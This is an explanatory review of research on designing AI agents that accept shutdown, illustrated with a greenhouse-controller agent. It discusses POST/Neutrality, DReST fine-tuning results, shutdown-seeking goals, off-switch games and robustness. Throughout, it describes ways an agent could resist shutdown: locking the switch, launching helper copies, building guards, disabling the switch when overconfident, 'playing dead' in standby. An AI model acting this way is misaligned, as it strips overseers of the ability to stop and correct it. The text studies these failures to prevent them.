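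Such an agent plans as if nobody will ever switch it off. Suppose winter fuel costs 5 now and would save 20 in January, but there is a 95% chance that the staff will close the greenhouse in November. Buying the fuel loses 4 on average, yet the agent buys it because it ignores the possible closure.

A later version, causal indifference, has the agent plan as if something outside its control decided which instruction it will receive. This gives it a reason to prepare for a stop order, so it keeps the relay working and avoids building helpers that would ignore the order. But it still has no reason to tell the staff about a fault that would lead them to switch it off.

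### No preference about how long the run lasts

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between runs that last different amounts of time before shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a whole run. A greenhouse agent of this kind prefers thirty warm days to thirty cold ones, but has no preference between thirty warm days and sixty.

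In Thornley's proposal, the agent has no preference between two runs of different lengths, even after a small improvement to one of them, such as an extra warm hour in the longer run. When it has to choose between the lengths, it does so at random. If it instead scored the two runs equally, the extra hour would make it prefer the longer one.

Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would resist shutdown half the time, because outside training no action settles the length of a run for certain. The staff may still get in if the agent locks the switch cupboard, and they may not come if it leaves the cupboard alone. Both actions leave some chance of each length, so the agent can compare the two actions one length at a time.

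Thornley's numerical example uses paperclips, but it also works with points for time in range. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it earns 1 point today and has a 10% chance of running tomorrow, when it would earn 2 more. If it spends today fitting a lock to the switch, it earns nothing today and has a 90% chance of running tomorrow.

| Action | Total if off after today | Total if off after tomorrow | Expected total |
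|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Fit a lock | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total installs the lock, but Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because that gives a better result at both lengths. Thornley's agent never gives up anything to shift probability between lengths, a property he calls Neutrality. The proof assumes that an agent won't give up anything to change the odds between things it has no preference among. For example, a customer with no preference among five ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel that picks one.

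Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the agent should make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn 1 point today and nothing tomorrow, or spend today repairing the roof and earn 3 points tomorrow. The first option is better if the run ends tonight, and the second is better if it doesn't. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's utilities across the possible run lengths and ignores how its actions affect the odds of each length. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the repair scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent repairs the roof. Neutrality+ needs finitely many possible lengths, but Thornley says that careful scaling of the utilities can extend it to infinitely many, as an endless duty would require.

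The guarantee against resistance holds only when resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because time and energy used to resist can't also go towards the goal. A set-point agent may be an exception. If the air is in range and the heater has capacity to spare, fitting a lock might not raise D, however long the run. Neutrality then doesn't determine whether the agent fits the lock. The designer can prevent this by penalizing the agent for using energy or training it to dislike tampering, and even a weak dislike would be enough in this case.

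The definition of shutdown matters too. Thornley wants agents to be able to protect themselves from accidents, so shutdown can be defined as receiving a particular signal. A robot can then wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road, because being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. In the greenhouse, the definition has to include the wall switch. Otherwise the agent could treat someone cutting the power as an accident and try to prevent it.

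Thornley also discusses cases in which a neutral agent might still block shutdown:

- By accident: it might build something on top of the switch because that is the most convenient place. Several independent switches would help.
- As evidence of power: it might take surviving after resistance as a sign that it can achieve much more. Thornley expects it to put very little effort into resisting in such cases.
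- By committing in advance: it might build a guard that protects it only if it receives good news.

The guard can help the agent even though the agent doesn't care how long it runs. Suppose the agent earns 1 point on each of the first two days, and the third day is equally likely to be hard or mild. On a hard day it is certain to be running but earns nothing. On a mild day it earns 3 points if it is running, but there is an 80% chance that the staff will have switched it off. Runs that reach the third day therefore average 2.5 points in total. A guard that reduces the 80% to 20% raises this average to 3.33, because more of those runs now have a mild third day. If the guard also reduces the first day's earnings by 1 point, an agent following Neutrality+ rejects it, because the average totals for two-day and three-day runs sum to 3.33 with the guard (1 + 2.33) and 4.5 without it (2 + 2.5).

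Helpers are a harder problem for a set-point agent. One reply in a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't launch them, because the agent will do so if launching one looks good enough for each possible trajectory length. If the greenhouse agent's score includes the temperature after its own shutdown, a copy that keeps heating looks good for every length. Thornley replies that an exact copy would be neutral too, and that a capable copy that isn't neutral would be hard to make. The staff would still have to find the copy and switch it off.

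### Training agents to be neutral

An advantage of POST is that researchers can try to train it. Cullen and colleagues used a reward called DReST. The agent plays through the same small world many times and earns less for run lengths it has already chosen often, so it does best by varying the length at random and performing as well as possible within each length.

They first trained agents to collect coins in grid worlds with a button that delays shutdown. On new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 out of 1 for how randomly they chose the length of a run. These agents collected 74% of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, 11% and 18% more than agents with an ordinary reward.

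The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts that offered good and bad options for short and long runs. Training reduced Qwen's probability of choosing a long run from 99.5% to 49%, and afterwards both models almost never picked an option that was bad for its length.

Another test resembled the choice about the lock. In each of 500 prompts, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for every length. A simple maximiser would accept this trade because it always raised the expected score, but a neutral agent would not.

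| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so this is evidence that training for POST also promotes Neutrality. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent will never give anything up to influence shutdown, and the observed rate was 30%. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better for every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule of avoiding such influence. When influencing shutdown required no sacrifice, Qwen was close to indifferent about doing it, so a greenhouse agent with spare heating capacity might use that capacity to influence its own shutdown.

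### Agents that want to be switched off

Cullen and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson to make shutdown the agent's final goal and useful work the means of reaching it. For example, the staff might promise to switch the greenhouse agent off after it has kept the greenhouse in range for a week. The agent would then have no reason to resist shutdown. It would also have a reason to heat the greenhouse, as long as it believed the promise and had no quicker way to get itself switched off.

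The main difficulty is that the agent may find a quicker way to get shut down than doing its job. If being off is worth 1 when it happens and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per hour, shutdown after a week of good work is worth only about 0.18 now. Overheating the tomatoes would be more attractive if it had even a 20% chance of making the staff shut the agent down at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent with this kind of goal as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of working.

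Giving an agent the goal of being switched off is awkward when its task never ends. The staff can't use shutdown as a reward for finishing, so they would have to switch the agent off at intervals and restart it. If its goal is to stay off, it has a reason to prevent the restart, perhaps by damaging its own computer just before a scheduled shutdown. A goal of being switched off once per run would avoid this, but the staff would need a separate safeguard against one run affecting the next.

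### Agents unsure what the staff want

The remaining design gives the agent the goal of doing what the staff want but leaves it uncertain what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extended it. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The AI and the person receive the same payoff, but in the original game only the person knows what it will be.

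Suppose the greenhouse agent is about to heat the air overnight. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the staff want this, which would make heating worth 1, and a 20% chance that they have started a pest treatment, which would make heating worth −3. Heating at once is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. If the agent waits, the staff allow the heating when they want it and stop it when they don't, so waiting is worth 0.8 on average. The agent therefore benefits from a working off switch.

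This benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the staff want heat, acting at once is worth 0.96 and waiting 0.99. If the staff also make the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth only about 0.94, and the agent does better by disabling the switch. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent must model its own uncertainty to stay under the supervision of a person who sometimes errs. An agent that runs a greenhouse for years will learn the staff's habits, so its uncertainty may be lowest when an unusual order arrives. If it wrongly assumed from the start that nobody ever chills a greenhouse, it might dismiss an order to chill it as an error.

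Garber and colleagues show that even perfectly rational people may not be enough when each side has private information. In their example, a person knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and the AI knows which system a piece of code suits. The payoffs for running the code are:

| Person's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

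All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has, so the best they can do is allow the code to run only on version 2.0. The average value is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the AI therefore acts without asking half the time.

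A greenhouse agent is in a similar position if it knows the state of its boiler and the staff know about the pest. If the staff also know everything the agent knows, it can always defer to them without loss. But Garber and colleagues found examples where the person knew only some of what the AI knew, and giving the person more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often. A limited channel for messages can also make the AI defer less often. If the agent can report everything it observes, it can leave the decision to the staff.

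These results assume that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the agent and the people overseeing it want the same thing. In a greenhouse, asking about every heater setting would soon burden the staff, and an agent that still partly wanted 18 to 22 °C for its own sake wouldn't have the same goals as they do.

### The price in performance

Thorstad argues that some designs for accepting shutdown, such as POST, impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they give up too much performance. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a longer run. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. The neutral agent would still get the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness,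 because its result is compared only with the best possible result for the run length it chose.

Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to this argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax argument fails because the taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its owner may still prefer the long run and be worse off because of the agent's choice.

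Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They avoided counting total coins because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to get a high total, and they wanted to remove that preference. Thornley also replies that a deployed agent would follow Neutrality+ and not pick run lengths at random, so the greenhouse agent would repair the roof and fill the fuel tank as an ordinary agent would. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested whether agents trained this way are useful in the ordinary sense.

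The neutral agent still has a drawback, which Thornley calls recklessness. Suppose the greenhouse agent can earn 1 point today by honest means or 2 by taking a neighbour's fuel. The staff will switch it off tonight with 99% probability if it takes the fuel and 1% if it doesn't, and running tomorrow would earn it another 100 points. Honesty is therefore worth 100 points on average and theft 3. The neutral agent takes the fuel anyway, because theft earns one point more whether it is switched off tonight or runs tomorrow. Thornley answers that the agent will let the staff switch it off and retrain it to count theft as a loss. That is reasonable if the harm is a tank of fuel, but less so if the agent's first mistake kills the crop.

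The more likely an agent is to resist shutdown without one of these designs, the more performance is worth giving up for it. Thorstad thinks the case for widespread resistance is weak, which would make a large loss of performance hard to justify. A backup thermostat may remove most of the incentive to resist with a smaller loss than any of these designs, except when the staff want the greenhouse to cool. In that case, some loss of performance may be justified to get a shutdown switch that works.

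### Small changes and playing dead

Even if a design works in testing, the real greenhouse will differ from the test. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, a 2024 paper by Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, examines whether an agent that goes to an off state will still do so after a small change. For agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward, the researchers measure the difference between two worlds by comparing the rewards for each action and the states it leads to, then repeating the comparison from those states, and so on.

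Suppose that in the test, every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches the off state within N steps on average. The researchers prove that in a sufficiently similar world, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches it within N + 1 steps. The theorem therefore allows both the agent's policy and its surroundings to vary somewhat. It also requires that no other state in the new world closely resembles the off state.

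Without that last condition, the result can fail completely. Suppose a stop order cuts the power in the test but puts the installed greenhouse controller into a standby mode, from which the agent has a tiny chance of waking each hour. By the researchers' measure, the test and the greenhouse are almost the same. Yet every nearly optimal policy in the greenhouse may go into standby, wake up later and never reach the off state. The researchers call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour in simulated organisms. A switch that physically cuts the power is safer in this respect than a command that puts the software to sleep.

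The theorem's safety condition is also weak, because it requires only that the agent shut down eventually. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance per hour of breaking down for good would meet it with N equal to a million hours, or about 114 years. An agent could also meet it while resisting a stop order for a while before obeying. For a greenhouse agent, it makes more sense to apply the theorem to what happens after a stop order and require a small N.

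The other part of the paper covers systems with a fixed policy, such as language models. A language model turns its input into a list of numbers, and inputs with similar meanings usually have similar numbers. The researchers prove a limit on how quickly the chance of shutdown can fall as those numbers move away from the tested ones, so a stop order in slightly different words should work nearly as well as the one the staff tested. But the proof may cover only differences too small to matter in practice, so the staff would still need to test the orders they expect to give.
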